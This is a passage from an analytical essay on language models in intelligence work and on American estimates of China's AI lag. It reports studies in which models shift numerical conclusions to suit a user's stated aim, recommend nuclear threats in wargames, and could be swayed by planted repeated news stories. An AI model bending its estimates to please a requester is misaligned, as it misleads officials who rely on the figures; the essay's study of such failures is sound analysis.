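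If the account is right, the analyst and the officers who planned the boarding misplaced their trust in different ways. The analyst accepted the chatbot's answer without enough checking, which is automation bias. The officers did not know that a machine had written the report, and they trusted its format, which normally means that trained people have checked the contents. Moscow similarly trusted priority cables from the KGB's London station that repeated newspaper stories. Training the officers to be wary of AI would not have helped unless someone had also told them that AI was involved.

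Experiments on automation bias match the analyst's mistake better. In the September 2026 study of decisions made with AI advice, people were less accurate when the advice was confident but wrong, yet just as sure of themselves. Nobody has published a similar trial with analysts judging a rival's weapons. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that the same false confidence could reach national leaders, because AI may shape the information they see well before anyone considers using a nuclear weapon.

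A more accurate model does not necessarily lead to far fewer false reports, because people check less when they rarely find mistakes. Suppose a model gets 5 percent of reports wrong and its readers catch four-fifths of the errors, so 1 percent of all reports go out wrong. A better model gets only 1 percent wrong, but its readers have grown used to its accuracy and catch only a tenth of the errors, so 0.9 percent go out wrong. If the agency also produces ten times as many reports because they are cheaper, it sends out nine times as many false ones.

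The opposite error would have been much harder to discover. If the chatbot had mistaken weapons components for ordinary machine parts, no aircraft would have taken off and nobody would have had a reason to reread the report. Most of the AI mistakes that become public are therefore probably false alarms, even if models miss real weapons just as often.

### When the request contains the answer

The way someone asks a question can also lead a model to a wrong answer. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested this with invented price records for 50 hospitals, 18 of which had merged with others. They made mergers raise prices by 7 to 10 percent in three departments and not at all in three others, for an average increase of about 4.2 percent by the end of the period. Finding this effect took some statistical skill because the increases were gradual and the records were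 very noisy.

The researchers gave the data to 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI and asked for an analysis, wording the request in three ways. The neutral version asked the models to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. The second began "I want to show that hospitals raise prices", and the third "I want to show that hospitals did not raise prices". They repeated each request 15 or 30 times per model, then did the same with the figures relabelled as shop sales. This produced 2,160 answers in all.

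The models that were most accurate when asked neutrally often changed their estimates most under pressure. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reported much smaller effects when the user wanted to show no effect. The best models generally gave higher estimates when asked to show an increase. The overall pattern was the same in the shop data.

Allen and Peterson measured the movement as a share of the neutral answer:

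(neutral estimate − estimate under pressure) / neutral estimate

Suppose a model estimates that a rival has 120 launchers when asked neutrally, but 48 when the user wants to show that the rival has few. The score is (120 − 48)/120, or 0.6, meaning that the wording cut the estimate by 60 percent. A model whose estimate didn't change would score 0. The formula covers only pressure to find a smaller effect, so the study's main evidence concerns underestimates on request. A finance ministry that doesn't want to pay for a response could get an underestimate as easily as an air force could get an overestimate.

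Allen and Peterson argue that a model could respond to "I want to show" by choosing a more favourable presentation or adding caveats, while keeping its number fixed. They are replying to the objection that the phrase is a request for advocacy, and that a helpful assistant should make the best case it can. Keeping the number fixed seems right for intelligence work, where it may reach readers who never see the request. A language model would readily have accommodated the CIA analysts who wanted to prove that Iraq's aluminium tubes were for centrifuges.

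An analyst's superiors may want a particular answer. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that US intelligence officers are learning from firings and withdrawn security clearances to stay silent. An analyst under that pressure might unknowingly word a language model prompt to favour the welcome answer, then cite the output as independent support.

Newer models in the test tended to be more accurate but less steady. This pattern may not last, because developers could train models to hold their conclusions under pressure, and all fourteen models date from before March 2026. The task was also far from intelligence work, where evidence about a concealed weapon is usually thinner than five years of price records and more open to interpretation. That might make models even less steady, but nobody has measured the effect.

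### Forecasting in the middle of a war

A fair test of forecasting needs events that the model cannot have read about in training. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested five models on the outbreak of the war with Iran, which began after all five were trained. They chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March 2026, gave the models only the news published before each one, and asked for probabilities for 42 developments, such as whether Iran would retaliate or gas prices would rise.

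The researchers scored the answers as 1 minus the average gap between the stated probability and the outcome. A perfect forecaster would score 1, and one who always said 50 percent would score 0.5.

| Subject of the questions | Average score of five models |
|---|---|
| Economic effects | 0.79 |
| Outbreak of the war | 0.74 |
| Spread to other countries and new kinds of target | 0.67 |
| Political signals and leadership | 0.67 |
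| All questions | 0.72 |

The models did best where one event leads fairly directly to another. They averaged 0.85 on what would follow when Qatar stopped producing liquefied gas. They did worst, at 0.55, on whether more countries would join the nine already involved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 0.35 on that question, well below what it would have got by answering 50 percent every time. Estimates of hidden capabilities need both kinds of reasoning. Estimating how much fuel a known reactor can produce is more like the gas question, while judging whether a government has decided to build a bomb is more like the political ones.

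The scoring rule behind these numbers rewards claims of certainty, as does the one in Friedman and Zeckhauser's example about Syria's president. GPT-5.4 had the lowest overall score, 0.63, but Li and colleagues think some models scored worse partly because they were more cautious. Some outcomes were also still open when the researchers stopped counting, so an event they marked as not having happened might have happened later.

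Li and colleagues did not test skilled human forecasters on their questions. They cite ForecastBench, a 2024 test using questions whose answers nobody yet knew, in which expert forecasters were substantially more accurate than language models. Models have changed too much since then for us to infer from that result whether experts are still more accurate. They also cite a 2025 study that found models usually revised their forecasts too little, and inconsistently, when new evidence arrived. An analyst relying on such a model might be slow to notice a rival's build-up and equally slow to drop a false alarm.

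### Public reports, true and planted

On 27 February, the day before the first strikes, news reports said that Omani mediators saw "significant progress" in talks between the United States and Iran. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash weighted these reports heavily and treated the American military build-up mainly as a bargaining tactic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 put more weight on the build-up and rated diplomacy less likely to succeed. Two days later, Gemini erred in the other direction. It rated British entry into the war as fairly likely, partly because opposition politicians were loudly demanding it, although Britain had no warships in the Gulf.

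The models treated some of the news sceptically. They largely discounted Iranian officials' most extreme threats, and they predicted that the fighting would continue despite rumours that Iranian intelligence was secretly exploring a ceasefire. But the two mistakes suggest how a government might deceive a model, by making friendly talks look productive or by having many people demand a war that their leaders do not intend to fight.

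The number of times a story appears may affect a model's forecast as much as what the story says. Li and colleagues deliberately left duplicates in the news they supplied, so a story that several outlets had copied appeared several times. This was realistic, but they did not repeat the test without the copies, so we cannot tell whether repetition changed the forecasts. They also did not plant a false story. A direct test would insert one invented report about a secret factory into a large file of real news, then five copies, then twenty, and measure how far the estimate moved each time. If twenty copies moved it further than one, a rival could raise or lower the estimate by paying for some websites to repeat a rumour.

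Official statements pose a similar problem. In a 2026 test of models' advice on nuclear policy, a quarter of a small sample of answers advising China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. That is sensible in advice to China, but a model estimating what China might be hiding would have to consider whether a public promise is sincere. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded the programme the treaty banned.

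### Recommending force is not counting weapons

Most experiments on language models and war have tested what models advise a country to do. In an earlier wargame by Rivera and colleagues, models controlling invented nations tended to escalate suddenly and start arms races. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated part of that game with a single small model, Mistral-7B. The model played eight nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Each action had a score, from −2 for the most peaceful to 60 for a nuclear strike.

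With the usual amount of randomness in its answers, the model averaged 6.37 points per nation. Cutting the randomness almost to zero reduced the average by 48 percent. The average fell by 57 percent when the model was asked to write down ways of reducing the danger before it acted, and nuclear attacks, which had been rare, stopped. Adding a short summary of research on escalation changed the average by only about 8 percent.

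Elbaum and Panter show that simple changes by a user can make a language model much less aggressive, and they conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But fewer than fifty words in a request of about 1,800 were enough to cut the aggression score by more than half, so a careless or hostile instruction might raise it as much. They also did not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their aims. A low score is a good sign if the danger is accidental war, but a country that never shows force may invite an attack.

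*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the larger and more recent test, put 151 nuclear-policy scenarios to eight models from American and Chinese developers. It varied the country that the model advised and asked every question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In crises, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8 percent (ERNIE) to 23 percent (GLM). Almost all of these were threats. Every model recommended actual use in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude never did.

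The country that the models were advising affected their choices more than the wording of the prompt did. They chose nuclear options 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and about 10 percent of the time when advising the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in how the two countries would fight. Sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake, and that a nuclear strike was possible, raised the rate significantly for only three of the eight models, by at most 8 percentage points.

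Evidence that models favour arms races is mixed. When asked whether a country without nuclear weapons should build them, the models advised against it at least 99 percent of the time. But GLM and Gemini advised countries against cooperating on agreements to limit nuclear arms about 70 percent of the time. A model's advice in one kind of case is therefore a poor guide to its advice in another.

None of this is evidence about how well a model can estimate a rival's weapons. A model that readily threatens nuclear war might still count missiles accurately. But a model's advice and its estimates could be connected if an analyst asks what a rival will do and the model answers with what it would advise. A model that almost never recommends building the bomb would then miss secret bomb programmes, such as the one in South Africa, a country in the scenarios that did build nuclear weapons. This error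 would be a form of mirror-imaging, but the experiment did not test for it.

| Study | Task | Was there a right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Allen and Peterson | Estimate an effect from hospital data | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | Forecast public events in a war | Usually, after a week or more |
| Elbaum and Panter | Choose a nation's actions | No |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend a policy | No |

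None of the four required a model to estimate the size of a concealed force. The closest real case is the report about the Chinese ship, but one failure cannot show how often models fail. Old cases such as the missile gap would not make a fair test, because their outcomes are in the models' training data. Li and colleagues cite research showing that telling a model to pretend not to know an outcome does not reliably work. Researchers could instead invent a country with a fixed number of missiles, generate photographs, intercepts and defectors' stories about it, and mix in some lies. They could then compare models' estimates with those of human analysts and see whether either group tends to overestimate or underestimate.

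### Why a hundred models may count as one

An intelligence agency that distrusts one language model's estimate may average the estimates of a hundred models. This works if their errors are independent, because estimates that are too high offset those that are too low. But language models are trained on much of the same text, and the agency would also give them the same reports and the same question, so their errors may not be independent.

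Suppose each of n models makes errors with variance s², the average squared size of an error around the models' shared bias. Suppose also that the errors of any two models have a correlation of r, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. To find the variance of the average, add up the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances between pairs, each equal to rs², then divide by n²:

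(ns² + n(n − 1)rs²) / n² = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

Adding models shrinks the second part but never the first. Dividing s² by the result gives the number of independent models that would do as well:

1 / (r + (1 − r)/n)

If an agency averages the estimates of 100 models whose errors have a correlation of 0.8, the result is equivalent to averaging 1/(0.8 + 0.002), or about 1.25, independent estimates. The typical error is only about 10 percent smaller than if the agency had asked one model.

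| Correlation of errors | 5 models are worth | 100 models are worth | Limit, however many models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Any bias that all the models share adds to this, and averaging doesn't reduce it. If every model takes a government's public promises at face value, the average of their estimates will be biased in the same way.

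Nobody has measured r for estimates of hidden weapons. Jensen and colleagues offer a hint that it depends on the subject. They compared eight models two at a time, and 27 of the 28 pairs gave significantly different patterns of answers about escalation, but none did about whether to build nuclear weapons. On that question, asking all eight models added little to asking one. But the questions had no right answers, so the study compared the models' opinions, not their errors, and two models can differ in how often they recommend threats and still make the same mistakes.

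The wording of a question can also make different models' answers more correlated. In Allen and Peterson's test, asking the best models from four competing companies to show that prices had not risen moved their answers in the same direction. An official who sent a slanted question to all four would get similar answers and might well mistake the agreement for confirmation.

Asking one model many times helps even less, since it removes only the chance variation between answers. That variation is large. In the nuclear test, all five of a model's answers agreed on just 43 percent of the escalation questions, ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. On 24 percent of them, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. A user who asks once may get an unusual answer without knowing it. But consistent answers aren't necessarily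 right or even cautious, since Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

Human analysts share assumptions too, as the American estimates of 500 Soviet bombers and then 500 missiles showed. The formula also applies to them, so it helps to combine estimators who make different mistakes. If a person and a model have errors of the same size that correlate at only 0.2, the average of their estimates is as accurate as the average of 1.7 independent ones, which is better than the hundred similar models achieve. This gain depends on the person writing down an estimate before seeing the model's.

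### What models could add

In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, argues that the American agencies could become obsolete before they know it if they don't change how they work. Language models should be compared with analysts as they are, and the British trial of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) found plenty of inconsistency among analysts. Software can apply a fixed rule to thousands of items. An agency can also measure how much a language model's answers vary by asking it the same question a hundred times, which wouldn't work with a person because they wouldn't answer afresh each time.

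Models can also read far more than an analyst can. By the last of the 11 moments in the Iran study, the researchers had collected 1,787 articles totaling about 889,000 words, which would take a person almost 60 hours to read at 250 words a minute. But they gave the models only the newest 480,000 characters, or roughly 80,000 words. An agency that also drops older articles may lose an early clue, so it needs to know what its software leaves out.

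Generating alternative explanations is perhaps the most promising use of language models. An analyst who suspects a missile depot can ask for the strongest case that the site is an ordinary warehouse, then for the evidence that would distinguish the two. Models tend to argue for whatever a user wants, which helps here as long as the analyst asks for both cases and weighs them separately. For the Chinese ship, someone could have asked a model what innocent cargo would fit the same manifest. The model might not have found the right answer, but asking would have taken almost no effort and might have prompted someone to check.

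Models could also help agencies track the accuracy of their forecasts, which most do not do. Allen and Peterson used GPT-5.2 to extract the conclusions and methods from all 2,160 answers. A person checked 46 of them and agreed with the model about 95 percent of the time on whether an answer reported the effect as statistically significant. An agency could similarly use a model to find the forecasts in thousands of old reports, but it would still need people to extract the difficult ones. Li and colleagues read every answer themselves to extract the probabilities because they found this more reliable than automatic methods. Intelligence reports could be harder to process, because many give only a word such as "might", whereas Li and colleagues' models had been told to give a number.

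Writing under a pen name as a counterintelligence analyst, Martin describes intelligence in *AI and Expertise* as delegation, in which leaders rely on others to observe and interpret what they cannot see for themselves. A minister could never personally verify a satellite analyst's count, so relying on someone else's judgment is not new. A language model adds another step between the evidence and the minister, and perhaps no person in the chain has interpreted the evidence.

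### Five proposed safeguards

In June 2026 a researcher at the National Intelligence University proposed five safeguards for analysis that uses generative AI. Under the proposal, agencies would mark which parts of a report came from AI and describe the prompts used to produce them. They would keep human methods such as dissent, devil's advocacy and structured techniques at the centre of analysis. They would also use several models together with human judgment, train analysts in AI's weaknesses, and keep records that let reviewers see when AI contributed to a mistake.

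In the experiment with the hospital data, a few words in the requests changed the conclusions, which is a strong reason to disclose requests to readers. A reader who knows that an analyst asked a model to "show" something can discount the answer or ask again neutrally. Marking AI's contribution might also have led someone to question the report about the Chinese ship before the aircraft took off. But if the CIA puts AI into every analytic platform, nearly every report will carry a mark, and readers will stop noticing it. A useful mark would tell readers whether the model corrected the spelling or identified the cargo. Agencies could also require analysts to ask a model each important question neutrally and then slanted each way. If the three answers differ widely, the reader should see all of them.

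Less evidence supports relying on structured techniques. ACH, the best known, did not make analysts more accurate in the British trial. Dissent has a better record in individual cases. The Army was right to object to the missile estimate in 1960, and the Department of Energy was right about Iraq's tubes, but neither dissent changed the main conclusion.

Using several models is worthwhile when they make different errors, which an agency can check by scoring them on questions with known answers. Without that check, agreement among models may give the reader false confidence. The proposal sensibly includes human judgment, although an analyst who reads the models' answers first is likely to be influenced by them.

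Training is harder to assess. Short courses in probability made forecasters more accurate in the tournaments, but nobody has shown that a course on AI's weaknesses makes analysts better at catching a model's errors. Such a course could also make them reject correct answers, including a true warning about a hidden weapon, so a fair trial would count both kinds of mistake.

Records and reviews could provide the evidence that the other four safeguards lack, but only if they cover more than known mistakes. Reviewers who start from known mistakes will mostly find false alarms like the one about the ship, because a weapon that a model overlooked may stay hidden for years. Suppose an agency issues 10,000 AI-assisted reports a year and checks 200 of them at random. It should find about two wrong reports if the overall error rate is 1 percent, and about ten if it is 5 percent. The checkers can compare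 a model's summary with the original intercept, count how many separate sources it really used, and read the ship's manifest, although they cannot look inside a rival's closed silo.

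## American estimates of China's AI, 2025 and 2026

Many of China's best AI models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, so American evaluators can test them on their own machines. They still have to estimate how many chips Chinese companies own, what their models cost to train, and how the Chinese army uses AI. In the summer of 2026, published estimates of China's lag behind the United States ranged from a couple of weeks to eleven months.

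### DeepSeek's chips and its $5.6 million model

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model that came close to the best American ones. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of training it at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 each. The training took about two months on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. In January 2025 DeepSeek's next model, R1, made the company famous, and many people took $6 million to be the price of catching up with the United States.

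DeepSeek had claimed much less than that. Heise's *DeepSeek* quotes the company's caveat that the sum covers only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. The rent is also hypothetical, since DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres.

SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated in *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips. The firm put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to run them.

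Other people had already carelessly reported the 50,000 Hopper chips as 50,000 H100s, the fastest Hopper chips sold at the time of the first export controls. Patel and colleagues counted only about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s, which calculate equally fast. The rest, some still on order, were apparently H20s, which Nvidia had slowed down to comply with American export rules. By Nvidia's specifications, an H20 does about 15 percent as many calculations per second as an H100. If the other 30,000 chips were all H20s, the whole fleet could train models about as fast as 24,500 H100s, or about half as fast as 50,000 H100s.

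DeepSeek's figure and SemiAnalysis's could both be right. A fleet of 50,000 chips provides 438 million chip-hours a year, and the V3 run would have used less than 1 percent of them. Patel and colleagues compared the $6 million to one line in a product's bill of materials. They also noted that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost tens of millions of dollars to train, which is a fairer comparison. V3 was still cheaper, but it came out half a year later, and at the rate of improvement they cite, the compute needed for a given result would have halved in that time.

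The evidence for DeepSeek's figure is better. Anyone who knows a model's design and how much text it was trained on can estimate how much computing the training took. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) did this with general formulas and arrived at about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported.

The evidence for the 50,000 chips is mostly indirect. High-Flyer bought 10,000 older Nvidia chips in 2021, before any export controls, and DeepSeek advertised access to tens of thousands of chips in its job postings. SemiAnalysis sells the detailed model behind its count to subscribers, so most readers cannot check it. Patel and colleagues also treated DeepSeek's silence about how much compute R1 took as evidence. They thought the omission was "not an accident", because the number would have revealed a larger fleet. They may be right, but companies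 leave numbers out of papers for many reasons. In September 2025 DeepSeek published a cost for turning V3 into R1, about $294,000, which again left out the earlier research.

An AI fact-checker also made a mistake with these numbers. In *DeepResearchEval* (2026), it examined the statement that V3 had cost $5.6 million and taken "2,788M" chip-hours. It spotted that the second number was a thousand times too high, which a human annotator had missed. But it also said the $5.6 million was an outside estimate that did not appear in DeepSeek's report, when the report gives that figure in a table. The final reviewer sided with the AI.

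### How many chips does Huawei make?

Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, makes the main domestic alternative to Nvidia's AI chips and keeps its output secret. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. He also warned against a false sense of security. SemiAnalysis later estimated that Huawei would ship about 800,000.

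Much of the fourfold difference may come from what each side counted. Kessler was describing production capacity, while SemiAnalysis included chips that Huawei could assemble from parts it already had. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in March 2025 that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip, for buyers secretly acting for Huawei. The newer Ascend chips join two dies, so 2 million dies would make a million chips, or 750,000 if a quarter failed during assembly.

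An accurate estimate of what Chinese factories could make might therefore miss most of what Huawei could sell. The high figure could overstate later sales, because the stockpile of Taiwanese dies would run out. Projecting 800,000 chips a year into the future would have required evidence that Chinese factories could replace those dies and that Huawei could get enough of the fast memory each chip requires. SemiAnalysis itself expected that memory to run short. American analysts made a related mistake in 1955, when their projections of Soviet bomber production included a second factory that did not exist.

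### Calculating compute

Estimates of chips matter mainly because they feed into estimates of compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI model. For a training run, the calculation is

compute = chips × speed × share of speed used × time.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips for about 4.9 million seconds. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so if the chips averaged 35 percent of their top speed, the training took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates 3.4 × 10²⁴ and rates its figure "Confident".

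For a concealed training run, an analyst would have to guess all four factors. Suppose each guess could be off by a factor of two in either direction, as one standard deviation, and the errors are independent. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add, and so do the variances of the logarithms. The standard deviation of the total is then

√4 × log 2 = 2 log 2 = log 4,

which means a factor of four either way. With a central estimate of 3.5 × 10²⁴, there are about two chances in three that the truth lies between 0.9 × 10²⁴ and 14 × 10²⁴. The top of that range is sixteen times the bottom.

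Even if a spy learned the exact number of chips, the other three factors would still leave the total uncertain by a factor of 3.3. An analyst who took the high value for all four factors to be safe would report sixteen times the central estimate, which has only about one chance in 44 of being too low. The errors also may not be independent. Someone who suspects a large secret fleet may also assume that its chips are the newest and its engineers the best, making all the guesses too high together.

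Even a correct estimate of compute would leave out much of what makes a model good. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result fourfold each year, and a claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the rate may be tenfold. At the lower rate, a laboratory whose methods are a year ahead needs only a quarter as much compute, so misjudging a rival's methods by a year is as serious as misjudging its compute by a factor of four.

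A laboratory can also train its models on a rival's outputs, a practice called distillation. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to extract Claude's abilities. We can't tell from the number of exchanges how much the Chinese models improved as a result. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China develops at home from what it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. They want to know how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. A rival that mostly copies would slow down too, while one that mostly develops its own methods would catch up.

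Military use is a third omission. Any country's army can download an open-weight model, but the model's scores don't show whether officers trust it or have connected it to weapons. The number of copies a country could run at once would also matter in wartime, and that depends on all its chips, including those never used to train a leading model.

### Months behind

The most common measure of the gap is how long ago American models had the abilities that the best Chinese model has now. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), every leading model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. In July 2026, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, put the gap at six to nine months (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).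 In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek placed its new model about three to six months behind the frontier.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also tested DeepSeek V4 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models, roughly level with GPT-5. CAISI calculated that V4 would look only about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report. CAISI had committed to its own tests in advance, and two of them were not public. The table compares V4 with GPT-5.5, the best American model CAISI tested.

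| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 | GPT-5.5 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of three | 96% | 98% | 2% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 96% | 6% |
| Fixing reported software faults | 74% | 81% | 9% |
| Abstract puzzles (not public) | 46% | 79% | 42% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (not public) | 44% | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges | about 32% | 71% | 55% |

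V4 did worst on three tests that DeepSeek's own report had left out, two of them unpublished. DeepSeek may have trained the model towards the benchmarks it reports, perhaps unintentionally, or chosen to report the ones on which it did well. Alternatively, the three tests may have been harder. Both models get nearly everything right in high-school mathematics, so those tests would reveal little of any gap between them.

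CAISI combines such tests using a method from the study of school exams. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)). On CAISI's rescaled version, 400 more points of ability multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4's. On a task that V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time, even though the two models are nearly tied in mathematics.

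Even within one evaluation, the lag depends on what is tested. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, matched an American model from six months earlier overall and one from four months earlier in cyber skills. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) likewise found that GLM-5.2 matched a model from February on narrow cyber tasks but one from the previous November on another kind of cyber test.

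These estimates are not fully independent. For example, CAISI, DeepSeek and Epoch AI all use the same set of graduate-level science questions. The estimates also mostly compare released models, so the lag between the best models inside American and Chinese laboratories could be longer or shorter than estimated.

### One model, several gaps

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington research institute, argued that China had "caught up" and that the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag was wrong. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 disagreed in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), comparing several measures of the gap. The table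 also includes a government cyber test from July.

| How to measure Kimi K3 | Result |
|---|---|
| Moonshot's own choice of 35 benchmarks | Ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and Claude Fable 5 on 12 |
| Artificial Analysis index, looking back | About 1.5 months behind |
| Epoch AI's index, looking back | About 5 months behind |
| Time for Moonshot to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, on its own trend | About 8.6 months after that model's announcement |
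| The same, on the trend for all Chinese models | About 11 months |
| Simulated attack on a company network | Step 17 of 32, against 28.5 for the best American models |

The two indexes differ because Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, gave 58 percent of the weight to short programming problems and tasks for AI agents, at which Kimi K3 was strong. Epoch AI's index accounts for how hard each benchmark is. The longest gaps depend on a forecast of how fast Chinese models will improve. If Moonshot stays on its own trend, it should match Mythos Preview around 23 December 2026, so part of this forecast can soon be checked.

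The cyber result also bears on a claim that Americans had underrated China. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that Kimi K3 appeared ten weeks after Amodei said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 well behind on cyber abilities, which were the subject of Amodei's estimate. It achieved none of the most serious exploits in 41 attempts, while the best American models averaged 20. It did complete the simulated network attack once in ten tries, which only a few American models had done before. The evaluators based its overall cyber score on a single benchmark and gave the score a wide margin of error.

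The measured gap also depends on when it is measured. Suppose Chinese laboratories release a leading model every four months, and each one matches American models from five months earlier. The gap is five months at each release and grows to nine months just before the next, although neither side has sped up or slowed down. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July and ninth by September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). By late November, Ahmed (2026) was reporting in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag might reach nine months.

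### Why percentages disagree

Newspapers often give the gap between American and Chinese AI as a percentage. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reported a gap of 2.7 percent in April 2026, based on Stanford University's AI Index. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) later reported an estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, that the gap had fallen from 9 percent in May to 6 percent in June. If the gap was already 2.7 percent in April, 6 percent in June could not be a record low on the same measure.

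A percentage shortfall also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of time or a fixed difference in usefulness. DeepSeek V4's shortfall was 2 percent in mathematics and 55 percent in hacking challenges, so an evaluator could report almost any figure in between by choosing the tests. Near the top of a scale, a small difference in score can mean a large difference in ability. For example, a model that gets 98 percent of tasks right makes twice as many mistakes as one that gets 99 percent right.

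In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 percent, "the lowest on record". Two months later, *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, reported that Chinese models had dropped out of the top ten on the Artificial Analysis index. The best of them, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 points, 28 percent below the 65 scored by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. According to Huxiu, the gap had been only four points in January.

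Part of that increase came from a change in the test. The latest version of the index gives 60 percent of the weight to unpublished questions and 55 percent to complex tasks for AI agents, both of which suit the American models. In little more than a month, the best American score then rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one, which widened the gap from 12 to 18. The American lead did grow, but by less than a comparison with January would suggest.

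### Who gains from which figure

Almost everyone who publishes these figures has an interest in them, though it is not always obvious whether that interest favors a higher or lower estimate. Anthropic wants tighter export controls on chips. The case for them is strongest if the American lead is large enough to be worth protecting and small enough to lose, and six to nine months fits both. Chhabra also said that the lead could have been a year to 18 months without distillation, which supports action against Chinese users of Anthropic's models. Anthropic can see some of the distillation in its own records, so it may well know more than outsiders, who cannot check how much distillation has shortened the lead.

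A low training cost makes DeepSeek look brilliant. The company would also have reason to stay quiet about any chips it obtained in breach of American rules. American laboratories can use belief in a large hidden fleet of chips to justify their own enormous spending. Nvidia, which wants to sell to China, has argued that export bans help Huawei, and a high estimate of Huawei's output strengthens that argument. But supporters of controls can use the same estimate to demand tighter limits on chipmaking equipment.

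Officials have policies to defend. Kessler's low figure for Huawei suggested that the controls he administered were working. Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, was also describing the success of a strategy he had helped design when he explained why the United States could keep its lead in *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (Seth, 2026). CAISI's conclusions deserve careful reading because it belongs to an agency that works to advance American leadership in AI, and a White House plan ordered it to assess the models of "adversary" countries. Still, it publishes its scores, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own result on a public science test to check that it was running the model properly.

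Chinese state media benefit from reporting a small gap, because it suggests that China is succeeding despite American restrictions. Statements against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. For example, DeepSeek admitted to a lag of three to six months when its chosen benchmarks implied about two months, and Huxiu told Chinese readers that their country's models were falling behind.

### Is this another missile gap?

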